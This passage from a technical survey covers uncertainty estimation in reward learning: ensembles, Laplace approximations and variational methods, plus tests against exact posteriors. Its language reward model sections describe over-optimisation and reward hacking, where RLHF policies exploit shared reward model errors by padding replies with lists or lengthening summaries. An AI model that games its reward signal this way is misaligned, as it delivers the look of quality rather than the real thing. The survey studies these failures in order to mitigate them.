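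Repulsion between members also creates diversity. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes a training loss that penalises members for having similar outputs, much like the term that keeps Bayes-GAIL's discriminators apart. Comparing outputs is better than comparing weights, because two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can have very different weights but compute the same reward. In the idealised version, the members approximate posterior samples if the penalty has exactly the right strength. In practice, users often tune the strength, so the ensemble's spread partly depends on their choice.

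The number of members limits the accuracy of all these ensembles. Even if five networks were independent draws from a normal posterior, the standard deviation calculated from them would typically be off by about a third.

### Whether an ensemble is approximately Bayesian

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that ensembles are a way of doing Bayesian inference, not an alternative to it. On their view, a method is Bayesian if it marginalises, meaning that its predictions average over many settings of the weights instead of relying on one. Very different settings of a modern network may fit the data equally well. An ensemble averages over several of them, whereas a Gaussian centred on one solution covers only close variants of it. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that ordinary training already amounts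 to approximating the posterior with a single spike, so an ensemble improves on it by using several.

One main objection to ensembles is that they don't converge to the posterior as they grow. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) makes this point, though it also reports that ensembles often outperform variational methods. More members only add more peaks, with no uncertainty around any of them. The one-decision example is the extreme case, where even a million networks have zero spread. The other main objection is that ensembles weight solutions by how often training finds them. If one peak holds 90% of the posterior probability but half the runs end at the other, each peak gets half the weight.

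Both sides can be right, because their claims partly concern different quantities. Wilson and Izmailov's case concerns averaged predictions, which may be accurate even when the spread is badly wrong. After one "go", the exact posterior gives a 70% probability that the agent will choose "go" again, and the ensemble stuck at 0.52 gives 74%. A test of predictions would barely detect the difference, even though the ensemble has no uncertainty about r.

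### Comparisons with long Monte Carlo runs

Until 2021, nobody had compared these methods with an accurately sampled posterior for a practical network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) produced one with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which ValueWalk also uses. The main test used a 20-layer image classifier and 40,960 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten categories, and ran on 512 specialised processors. Three separate runs gave 720 samples. Each sample took about 70,000 steps, and every step used the whole dataset. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

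The table gives two measures of how closely each method matched HMC. Agreement is the share of test images that the method and HMC put in the same category. Total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The corrupted images have added blur, noise and other damage.

| | Agreement | Total variation | Agreement, corrupted pictures | Total variation, corrupted pictures |
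|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC run against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| Single network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |

Stochastic-gradient samplers approximate MCMC by adding noise to ordinary training steps, and mean-field variational inference fits an independent normal distribution to each weight. HMC runs didn't agree perfectly with one another, so 94% agreement is the realistic ceiling. The ensemble closed about 70% of the gap between a single network and that ceiling, while variational inference closed 38%. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument, but most users don't have the compute to train anywhere near 50 networks.

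The measures compare averaged predictions, so they test the spread only indirectly. The ensemble's predictions were more confident than HMC's, which is more direct evidence about the spread. The comparison didn't include dropout or Laplace, although Izmailov and colleagues expected Laplace to miss many good solutions because it covers a single peak. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) later tested combinations of dropout and ensembling on the same kind of network. In several settings, these combinations gave more accurate posteriors than ordinary ensembles.

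HMC itself may not have explored the whole posterior. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most pictures, but some weights clearly followed different distributions in different runs. A more accurate posterior also did not always give more accurate predictions. HMC classified 89.6% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 88.5% for the ensemble, but on corrupted pictures it scored only 70.9%, compared with the ensemble's 77.0%.

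More recent work hasn't replaced this reference for large networks, and the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still relies on it. For small networks, good sampling is becoming practical. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples, often from networks with three layers of 16 units, and predictive quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 independent chains. ValueWalk's networks were similar in size, so a researcher could use such sampling to check an ensemble on a small reward-learning problem.

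Putting a normal distribution around each member of an ensemble adds the local spread that the ensemble lacks, but it may not improve predictions when the ensemble is large. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* on image, text and molecular data, using last-layer Laplace and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to the weights visited late in training. They ranked five methods by the log-probability of test data, with 1 as the best rank. For a single network, the average rank was 4.6 without either method, 3.1 with Laplace and 1.4 with SWAG. With 20 networks, the plain ensemble had the best average rank at 2.2, followed by SWAG at 3.1 and Laplace at 3.4.

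The Gaussians helped slightly on data unlike the training set but usually reduced accuracy on familiar data. For reward learning, performance in states that the demonstrations never covered may matter more than accuracy on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues didn't compare the results with HMC, so their results show which method predicts better but not which is closer to the posterior.

In states the data don't cover, the choice of method largely determines the uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* fitted a simple curve with four methods, including variational inference and a repulsive ensemble, using data from only part of the range. All four gave similar predictions and uncertainty where there were data. Outside that region, the width of the uncertainty depended on each method's built-in assumptions.

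## How uncertainty estimates perform in language reward models

A language reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then use it to pick the best of several new answers or to train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both uses favour answers with unusually high scores, which may be quite unlike the answers that people judged. Uncertainty estimates would be most useful for these high-scoring answers.

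The network's size, rather than planning, is the obstacle to computing an exact posterior for language reward models. Accurate sampling already took an extremely large amount of computation for a 20-layer image classifier, and language reward models can have billions of parameters. Researchers therefore use ensembles, dropout or Laplace approximations, often on only a small part of the network.

### When the score rises and quality falls

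Over-optimisation happens when further optimisation raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the answers. Measuring it directly would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a proxy reward model learns from the labels, and the gold model then scores the answers that score highest under the proxy.

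*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that in these experiments the gold score rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The KL divergence measures how far optimisation has moved the language model from its original behaviour. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 8.4 for n = 12,500.

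A few bad answers with high scores are enough to cause the decline. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One answer in 1,000 is gibberish with a true quality of −3, but the reward model gives it a score of 5. (The small worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality |
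|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.74 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.35 | −0.71 |

### Whether disagreement predicts error

An ensemble could flag the gibberish if its members disagreed about it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement predicts error on summaries of Reddit posts. They started each member from the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network on a resampled set of comparisons.

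The experiment used labels from an oracle, a reward model trained on the full human dataset, in place of the human labels, so that the right answers were known exactly. Each error was the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across ensemble members was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

Gleave and Irving judge these estimates to be of low quality, since a correlation of 0.36 explains only 13% of the variance. But even perfect uncertainty estimates wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because a large standard deviation only makes a large error more likely. Suppose every error is normally distributed with exactly the stated standard deviation, which typically varies between inputs by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. The rank correlation between the stated variance and the squared error would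 then be about 0.45. Nobody knows how much the correct standard deviation varies between these summaries, so the estimates may be better than a correlation of 0.36 suggests.

In their active-learning experiment, Gleave and Irving used the ensemble to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, each from 16 random candidates. Choosing the comparisons its members disagreed on most gave no more accurate a reward model than choosing at random. Poor uncertainty estimates could explain this, but Gleave and Irving acknowledge that it could also result from the comparisons all being about equally informative.

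They suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. Extrapolating from the rise between 3 and 42 members, they suggest that thousands might be enough. That seems optimistic, because adding members gives a more precise estimate of the spread that the training procedure produces but can't widen that spread if shared pretraining has made it too narrow.

### Penalising disagreement

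Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether acting on the disagreement prevents over-optimisation. Their main ensemble had five proxy models of 44 million parameters each, with the same training data but different random seeds. A gold model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. They compared three ways to combine the members' scores:

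- the mean;
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

In the gibberish example, suppose the misled members give the answer 5 and the others give it −3. With λ = 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, the combined scores are:

| Members misled | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
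|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −1.4 | −3 | −6.5 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.4 | −3 | −1.7 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The best of 1,000 ordinary answers has an average score of 3.2, so the mean often fails to reject the gibberish when four of the five members are wrong. The two cautious rules reject it in that case, but they also fail if all five are wrong.

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were flipped to imitate disagreement between human annotators. Using the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were flipped, but using the two cautious rules didn't in either case.

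In reinforcement learning, a harder test, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final quality. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times during training on the mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that optimising the mean leads the policy towards answers on which the members disagree, so their disagreement is informative.

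Randomly flipped labels are an easy kind of error to handle because they don't consistently favour any type of answer, whereas human errors can. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a summariser that copied the opening sentences, apparently because hurried labellers had preferred copies. Every member of an ensemble trained on those labels would learn the same preference.

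### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the shared-pretraining explanation directly, using human preferences. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They then built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these models. All members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretrained model, while each member of a pretrain ensemble has a different one.

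Because the preference likelihood depends only on score differences, a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing its predictions. This constant can differ between ensemble members, which causes problems when their scores are combined. Suppose three members score two answers (1, 2), (6, 7) and (−4, −3). All three score the second answer 1 higher than the first, yet their scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 5. Taking the lowest score would always use the third member's. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

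The 25 largest models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, averaging 71.4% on summaries with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they didn't. An ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning therefore misses much of the disagreement.

The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original model, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles use the mean score.

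| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion parameters | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion parameters | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The differences between combination rules were small, and the mean usually did as well as any other rule. Coste and colleagues had found a clear advantage for the cautious rules under label noise, so the advantage may depend on their synthetic setup.

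Pretrain ensembles didn't eliminate over-optimisation in RLHF. With the smallest reward models, reducing the KL penalty's weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's average score for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 when training used a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 when it used a pretrain ensemble. With the largest reward models and a weight of 0.01, the pretrain and fine-tune ensembles scored 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model. These scores don't account for how far each policy had moved from the original model, but they suggest that separate pretraining doesn't always add much.

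The larger reward model had learned from the same preferences as the models it evaluated, so it could share their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors.

### Errors that every member shares

The ensembles failed most clearly on patterns that all their members rewarded. After RLHF with a pretrain ensemble, about half of the assistant's replies were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the passages they copied. On another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

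Suppose each ensemble member's error has two parts, one shared by all members and one specific to that member. The spread between members measures only the specific part. If the shared part has a standard deviation of 2 and the specific part 0.5, the members' scores differ by about 0.5, but their average is typically off by about 2. Adding members averages out the specific errors but does not reduce the shared one.

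Pretraining ensemble members separately removes only one source of shared error, because they still have the same architecture and are trained on the same human preferences. If raters consistently prefer longer summaries than they should, even the exact reward posterior will concentrate on reward functions that overvalue length.

The lists suggest another cause. Preferred and rejected replies contained them about equally often, so there was little direct reason in the data to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues think RLHF moves the policy into regions where all the reward models make the same extrapolation errors. An exact posterior might have shown more uncertainty about lists, though this would depend on the prior over the network's weights.

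### A Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters

To get uncertainty from a single reward model, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied a Laplace approximation to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of fine-tuning that freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

new weights = W + B · A

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Yang and colleagues applied the linearised Laplace approximation to the trained correction, which gives a mean and a variance for each answer's reward. They then subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance from the score.

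The setup resembled that of Coste and colleagues, with a proxy model of 70 million parameters and the same number of answers per prompt. The single model's gold score fell at large n. Penalising uncertainty improved the results considerably, and the penalty grew with n, as expected if the chosen answers become less familiar. The two penalties performed about equally well.

Best-of-n sampling only picks among answers that the original language model produces. Yang and colleagues illustrate the danger of RLHF with a reply that repeats phrases about ensuring quality and integrity, which the proxy reward model scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. The original model would almost never write such a reply, so best-of-n sampling is a weak test of whether the Laplace variance would detect it.

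The formula for combining Laplace with an ensemble also leaves out disagreement between the members' means. It computes the variance of the members' average by assuming that their errors are independent, which is hard to defend because the members share their data and pretrained model. If five members each have a Laplace standard deviation of 1 and their means also differ with a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives a combined standard deviation of 0.45. Treating the members as alternative explanations, as in an approximate posterior, gives 1.41.

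### Larger models and cheaper ensembles

Fine-tuning several reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work shared most of the network between ensemble members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attached three linear output layers to one model with 1.3 billion parameters. In reinforcement learning, this ensemble reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison that found ensembles of LoRA adapters more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear layers.

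The success of the linear layers is surprising, because with a normal prior and full training, layers on identical features would converge to the same weights. Their differences must come partly from incomplete training, and the match with separate models may mean that the separate models weren't very diverse either. *UMM-RM* also describes methods that average the parameters of several reward models. Averaging can make a reward model more reliable on unfamiliar text, but it leaves only one model, so there is no disagreement between models to measure.

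The broadest comparison so far, *RewardUQ* (2026), covers ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of LoRA adapters, dropout, and a Laplace approximation on a linear output layer. The base models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but only up to 4 billion for the LoRA and dropout methods. Each method was trained on 62,000 to 273,000 preference comparisons. The main ranking rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones.

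Laplace was best in most settings but fell behind the small output networks on one of the three training datasets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with frozen features did much better on a model that had been trained on 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose one. Methods that also trained the features depended less on the base model. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that pretraining strongly influences the final reward model.

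Two details make it difficult to judge the posteriors from these results. First, the calibration measure for the uncertainty bounds only counts bounds that are too tight, so a method that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would have no error. The separate ranking discourages this, but neither measure shows whether the width is right. Second, the Laplace version leaves out the factor p(1 − p) in the curvature to save computation. In the one-decision example, this would reduce the standard deviation from 0.75 to 0.45 after one "go" (the exact value is 0.80) and from 0.57 to 0.16 after ten. A scaling factor on the bounds could partly compensate.

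*RewardUQ* didn't use its reward models to train policies, so it doesn't confirm or overturn the earlier results on over-optimisation, or show that the top-ranked method would best resist reward hacking.

### Variational methods for language models

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* adapts AVRIL, which trains a reward distribution alongside a single Q-function, to language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The adapted method, Approximated Variational Alignment, learns a posterior over the reward of each token in its context and generates text with a Boltzmann policy based on the Q-values. It has one version for demonstrations and another for preference pairs.

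Text generation suits AVRIL in one respect, because adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state, so the transition adds no random noise to the implied reward. But as in AVRIL's original imitation tests, evaluating the generated text measures the quality of the Q-function, not of the reward variances.

*X-KD* uses the same idea for distillation, which trains a small student model to reproduce the behaviour of a larger teacher. It infers a posterior over the reward function that would explain the teacher's behaviour. Its loss adds AVRIL's prior and consistency terms to an ordinary distillation term. It can use different distillation losses and doesn't need reinforcement learning.

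The paper reports better results than two established distillation methods on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, as well as greater data efficiency and a better trade-off between performance and diversity. These results all measure the student's output, and the improvement could come from the extra terms acting as a regulariser, whether or not the reward distribution resembles a posterior. The teacher's behaviour can't identify a unique reward, although the paper describes the student as learning in the teacher's original environment.

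*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a different variational approach to infer a distribution over a hidden reward variable from a few demonstrations in the prompt. This lets users adapt the reward model to new preferences without retraining it.

Process reward models score each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, train an ensemble of these and maintain a distribution over which member to trust at each step. Their method, BayesianPRM, works as follows:

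1. Generate several continuations from a partial solution and count how many reach the correct answer.
2. Give each ensemble member a weight that depends on how probable that count is under its prediction.
3. Train a network, using an ELBO, to predict these weights for partial solutions without such counts.
4. Shift weight towards the members with lower predictions, to counter overestimation.
5. Use the weighted average as the reward.

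Suppose three members predict success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and three of four continuations succeed. If the members start with equal weights, Bayes' rule changes the weights to 0.10, 0.34 and 0.56, which raises the weighted average prediction from 0.53 to 0.65. In step 4, BayesianPRM multiplies each weight by exp(−prediction/β₂) and rescales. With β₂ = 0.5, this lowers the average to 0.58.

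Qiao and colleagues describe the factor in step 4 as a likelihood, but it contains no data and only makes the estimate more pessimistic. Their reason is that a strong model often generates the training continuations while a weaker model uses the rewards. In their tests with a weaker model, the predicted success rates were too high on average. This bias comes from changing the model, but a distribution over ensemble members doesn't measure it.

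The posterior also can't include any reward outside the ensemble's range, so errors common to all members remain. If the true success probability in the example were 0.1, every set of weights would still give at least 0.3.

BayesianPRM is reported to give more accurate process rewards and better final answers on reasoning tasks with images. The accuracy result is more informative than a task score alone, but it covers only the weighted average, and the method discards the distribution's spread after computing that average. Success probabilities, unlike human preferences, are easy to check by generating more continuations, so researchers could test whether the true probability falls within the distribution's credible intervals as often as it should.

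## How close the approximations come to the exact posterior

An inferred reward can be wrong because there are too few demonstrations, because the model of the demonstrator is wrong, or because the method approximates the posterior badly. Suppose that "go" in the one-decision example has a true reward of 1. After one observation, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.61, which is too low only because there is so little data. If the observer assumes β = 2 but the agent's β is 1, unlimited data will produce a very narrow posterior around 0.5, because the model is wrong. AVRIL with λ = 0.9 uses the same model and observation as the exact calculation but gives a standard deviation of 0.37 instead of 0.80, and that difference must come from the approximation.

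Comparing inferred rewards with true ones mixes these errors together. Isolating the approximation error requires comparing a method's output with the exact posterior for the same demonstrations, prior and β. ValueWalk can sample from that posterior on small grids, and Bajgar and colleagues have used its samples to test AVRIL and QVIRL.

### Four measures of closeness

- **Wasserstein distance** is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For two equally large sets of samples of one reward, sort both sets, pair them off in order and average the gaps. The samples 0, 1, 2 and 1, 1, 4 have gaps of 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1.
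- **Log-density of the true reward** is the logarithm of the density that a method's posterior gives to the true value. Higher is better, and confident mistakes lower it sharply.
- **Coverage** is the share of true rewards that fall inside the method's credible intervals. For 90% intervals, it should be 90%.
- **Total variation between predicted policies** is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities, each averaged over a posterior. It is 0 when they match and 1 when they have no action in common.

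Computing the Wasserstein distance or total variation requires samples from the exact posterior, whereas the log-density and coverage can be computed from the true rewards alone, which any simulation can provide.

The next table applies all four to the one-decision example after one "go". (These are original calculations, as are the other worked figures below. The AVRIL row uses rewards sampled from its encoder.)

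| | Wasserstein distance | Average log-density | Coverage of 90% interval | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0 | −1.19 | 90% | 0 |
| Prior, ignoring the observation | 0.61 | −1.42 | 90% | 0.20 |
| QVIRL | 0.15 | −1.23 | 94% | 0.05 |
| AVRIL, λ = 0.9 | 0.34 | −2.30 | 56% | 0.01 |

A method that ignored the observation and returned the prior would have perfect coverage. The prior's 90% interval runs from −1.64 to 1.64, and the exact posterior also puts 90% of its probability there. The two match because the probabilities of "go" under r and −r add up to 1, so seeing "go" only moves probability from each negative reward to the positive reward of the same size. But the prior still has the wrong shape, since it gives a 50% probability that r is negative and the exact posterior gives 22%.

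AVRIL has poor coverage, but its predictions of behaviour nearly match those of the exact posterior. Its standard deviation is less than half that of the exact posterior, yet it gives the agent a 71% chance of choosing "go", compared with 70% under the exact posterior. Neither measure is enough on its own to judge a posterior.

### One hundred random grids

The main test comes from Bajgar and colleagues (2026), who generated 100 grids of 8 by 8 tiles. They drew each tile's reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, and used the same distribution as the prior for every method. A demonstrator with β = 2 provided five trajectories of five steps each. Every method was given β and the transition probabilities. The reference was a set of 5,000 samples per grid from ValueWalk.

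AVRIL had an extra advantage, because the researchers chose the λ that brought it closest to the reference on 10 held-out grids.

| | ValueWalk (reference) | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from the reference | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Log-density of the true reward | −2.432 | −2.437 | −7.568 |
| True rewards inside 90% intervals | 0.888 | 0.901 | 0.521 |
| Expert's action probabilities inside 90% intervals | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.727 |
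| Total variation from the reference policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |

QVIRL is closer to the reference on every measure. The log-densities must be averages over single tiles, since the joint density of 64 rewards would be far lower. The Wasserstein distances are presumably averages over single tiles too. A well-calibrated normal distribution with the reference's log-density would have a standard deviation of about 2.75, so QVIRL's Wasserstein distance is about 18% of a standard deviation, compared with 19% in the one-decision example. Two independent sets of 5,000 exact samples would differ by only about 0.07, so most of QVIRL's distance is approximation error rather than sampling noise.

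The prior alone would have done nearly as well on log-density and coverage. The true rewards are drawn from the prior, so its 90% intervals would contain 90% of them. The prior's average log-density would be −2.52, and QVIRL improves on that by only 0.08 and the reference by 0.09. With at most 25 demonstrated steps on 64 tiles, even the exact posterior differs little from the prior for most individual rewards. These two measures show that QVIRL isn't overconfident, but they are weak evidence that it learns the right amount from the demonstrations.

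AVRIL is much worse than the prior on both measures. It is probably also worse on the Wasserstein distance. Under Talagrand's inequality, a distribution's Wasserstein distance from a normal distribution is at most the normal's standard deviation times the square root of twice the KL divergence. If the reference is well calibrated, its average KL divergence from the prior is about 0.09, the same as its gain in log-density. The prior's average distance from the reference should then be at most about 1.2, whereas AVRIL's is 1.7.

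This is odd, because AVRIL returns the prior as λ approaches 0, so a small enough λ should have scored better than the one the researchers selected. Perhaps they didn't try values that low, in which case the tuning helped AVRIL less than it could have. But a lower λ would have improved AVRIL's score by making it use less of the evidence.

The inequality gives only an upper limit for the prior, so it is unclear how far QVIRL moves from the prior toward the posterior. A row for the prior in the published table would have shown this. Policies based on QVIRL's mean reward earn nearly as much as those based on ValueWalk's, which is other evidence that QVIRL learns from the demonstrations.

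### Why the policy distances are so similar

AVRIL's Wasserstein distance is 3.5 times QVIRL's, but its total variation is only 1.2 times as large. One likely reason is that total variation compares averaged policies. On a tile the demonstrator never visited, one sampled reward function may favour going left and another going right. Averaging the resulting policies gives every action a similar probability, and a method can match that without having learned anything.

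Suppose the reference gives one of the five actions a probability of 0.8 on each of 15 visited tiles and 0.28 on each of the 49 others, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other four actions. The total variation distance between a completely random policy and the reference would be 0.6 on the visited tiles and 0.08 on the others. The average would be 0.20, about the same as QVIRL's in the real test. These probabilities are invented, but they show that an average near 0.2 doesn't necessarily indicate accuracy. The gap between the two methods may be small because QVIRL's predictions are rather poor, not because AVRIL's are good.

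The calculation may also favour AVRIL. Its single Q-function can't give a distribution over policies, so in their grid experiments Bajgar and colleagues sample rewards from AVRIL's encoder and run a planner on each one, whereas QVIRL's Q-values come directly from its own approximations.

Total variation is also not very sensitive to which action ranks slightly higher. An agent that always takes the top-ranked action depends entirely on that ranking, and policies based on AVRIL's mean reward did worse than random ones on these grids.

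### Two grids with nine tiles

Bajgar and colleagues (2024) compared ValueWalk and AVRIL on a grid small enough to show the distributions themselves. The grid had a reward of 10 at the goal and −30 at an obstacle, and the methods were given 50 demonstrated steps and a prior with a standard deviation of 10. ValueWalk's samples mostly concentrated around the true rewards. For some tiles, AVRIL's distributions were so much narrower that the plots needed an axis magnified about four times. The true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were both extremely unlikely under AVRIL.

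The samples also captured relationships between tiles' rewards that separate distributions for each tile can't express. Nearly all of them gave the obstacle a lower reward than the two tiles below it, which explains why the demonstrator took the longer route. AVRIL treats the rewards as independent, so it can represent such a comparison only by making both distributions narrow. The test on 100 grids checks rewards one tile at a time, so it doesn't measure this kind of error directly. Only the policy measures depend on how the rewards vary together.

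On the 2026 paper's nine-tile grid, AVRIL produced five standard deviations below 0.2. The reference values, estimated from 2,000 ValueWalk samples, were between 40 and 64, so AVRIL's were at least 200 times too small. The reference values are not far below the prior's 66, so the demonstrations leave most of the original uncertainty in place.

QVIRL matched the reference well for the state values, but less well for the rewards computed from them. Many of the exact reward distributions had a long tail towards negative values, which a normal distribution can't represent, but QVIRL still got their means and variances roughly right. On another small grid, where only one reward was unknown, QVIRL's distribution over that reward was also close to ValueWalk's.

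### Limits of the tests

These results support QVIRL's approximation under favourable conditions, since the prior was normal and QVIRL fits normal distributions. For problems with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggested priors with peaks at both ends of the reward range, and QVIRL would probably fit the resulting posteriors less well.

The tests also used the grid version of QVIRL, so they provide no direct evidence about the extra errors in large problems, where a neural network produces the means and covariances, the program uses one next state at a time, and the user sets the weight of the prior.

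The demonstrations were also too short to show how QVIRL's loss handles repeated, evenly split choices. A test with hundreds of steps and several nearly equal routes would be more demanding.

The reference may not be exact, because ValueWalk's softmax slightly distorts its samples. Its coverage in the main test was 0.888 with a standard error of 0.004, about three standard errors below 0.9. The shortfall could also come from the grid generator, which turned the tenth of tiles with the highest rewards into terminal states. Terminal status was therefore evidence of a high reward, but the prior did not account for it. Either way, QVIRL's coverage is closer to 0.9 than the reference's, which is another reason not to use coverage to measure how closely an approximation matches the exact posterior.

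QVIRL and ValueWalk also share authors, and the AVRIL results depend on the same team's modified implementation.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the comparison on 100 grids. The closest evidence from another group is a plot by Mandyam and colleagues comparing samples from Ramachandran and Amir's method with AVRIL's on four tiles. The sampler's distributions were close to the true rewards, but AVRIL's was almost flat for one tile with a true reward of zero. An informative prior learned from other tasks didn't fix this.

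This plot suggests that AVRIL can also be too uncertain, as it is in the one-decision example when λ is small. But Mandyam and colleagues judged the methods by how tightly their posteriors concentrated around the true reward, and did not report the distance between AVRIL's posterior and the sampler's. They also wrote the sampler's likelihood without its full denominator, so it isn't clear that their samples come from the exact posterior under the Boltzmann model.

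*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable when it was used to choose which demonstrations to request. This result agrees with the later tests but isn't independent of them, because the papers share authors.

The 2026 paper repeated that kind of experiment on random grids. Each method selected the starting tiles for up to 30 additional five-step demonstrations, each time choosing the tile expected to reveal the most about the reward. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten additional demonstrations. Like the Lunar Lander experiment, this one tests whether QVIRL is most uncertain in the right places, but not whether the overall size of its uncertainty is correct.

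### Methods without an exact comparison

Nobody seems to have tested Bayesian REX or ensembles of reward networks in a comparable way. Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with an ensemble of T-REX networks and with dropout, but they did so by training Atari agents on the resulting rewards. Bayesian REX was better or competitive in every game except Beam Rider, where dropout did much better. The dropout network learned its own features from the rankings, without self-supervised tasks, so the scores reflect differences in features as well as posteriors.

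*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses ensembles and dropout to approximate the reward posterior from preferences. It reports that different random seeds were enough to make ensemble members diverge, but this does not show that they disagree as much as samples from the exact posterior would.

Zhou and Biyik compared their low-dimensional method with ensembles, dropout, Laplace and a sampling method. Their method often scored better even before it had chosen any questions, and they suggest that the ensemble, dropout and Laplace baselines may have overfitted the initial data. A method can therefore score better because it starts with a better reward model, regardless of how good its uncertainty estimates are.

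An exact comparison should be feasible for Bayesian REX because, once the features are frozen, only their weights are unknown and each proposal is very fast to evaluate. One could run several long chains from different starting points, confirm that they agree, and compare the published sampler against them. The same samples could be used to check an ensemble or a Laplace approximation on those features, but none of these checks would test the features themselves.

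### Checks without an exact posterior

When exact samples can't be obtained, predictions on held-out demonstrations can still reveal some failures. Bajgar and colleagues (2024) measured the log-likelihood of the expert's actions and the entropy of the predictions on 100 test trajectories for each of the cart-pole, double-pendulum and lander tasks. The entropy is high when a method spreads probability over many actions. With a correct model and exact inference, it can't rise on average as data accumulate, although it may rise in a single run.

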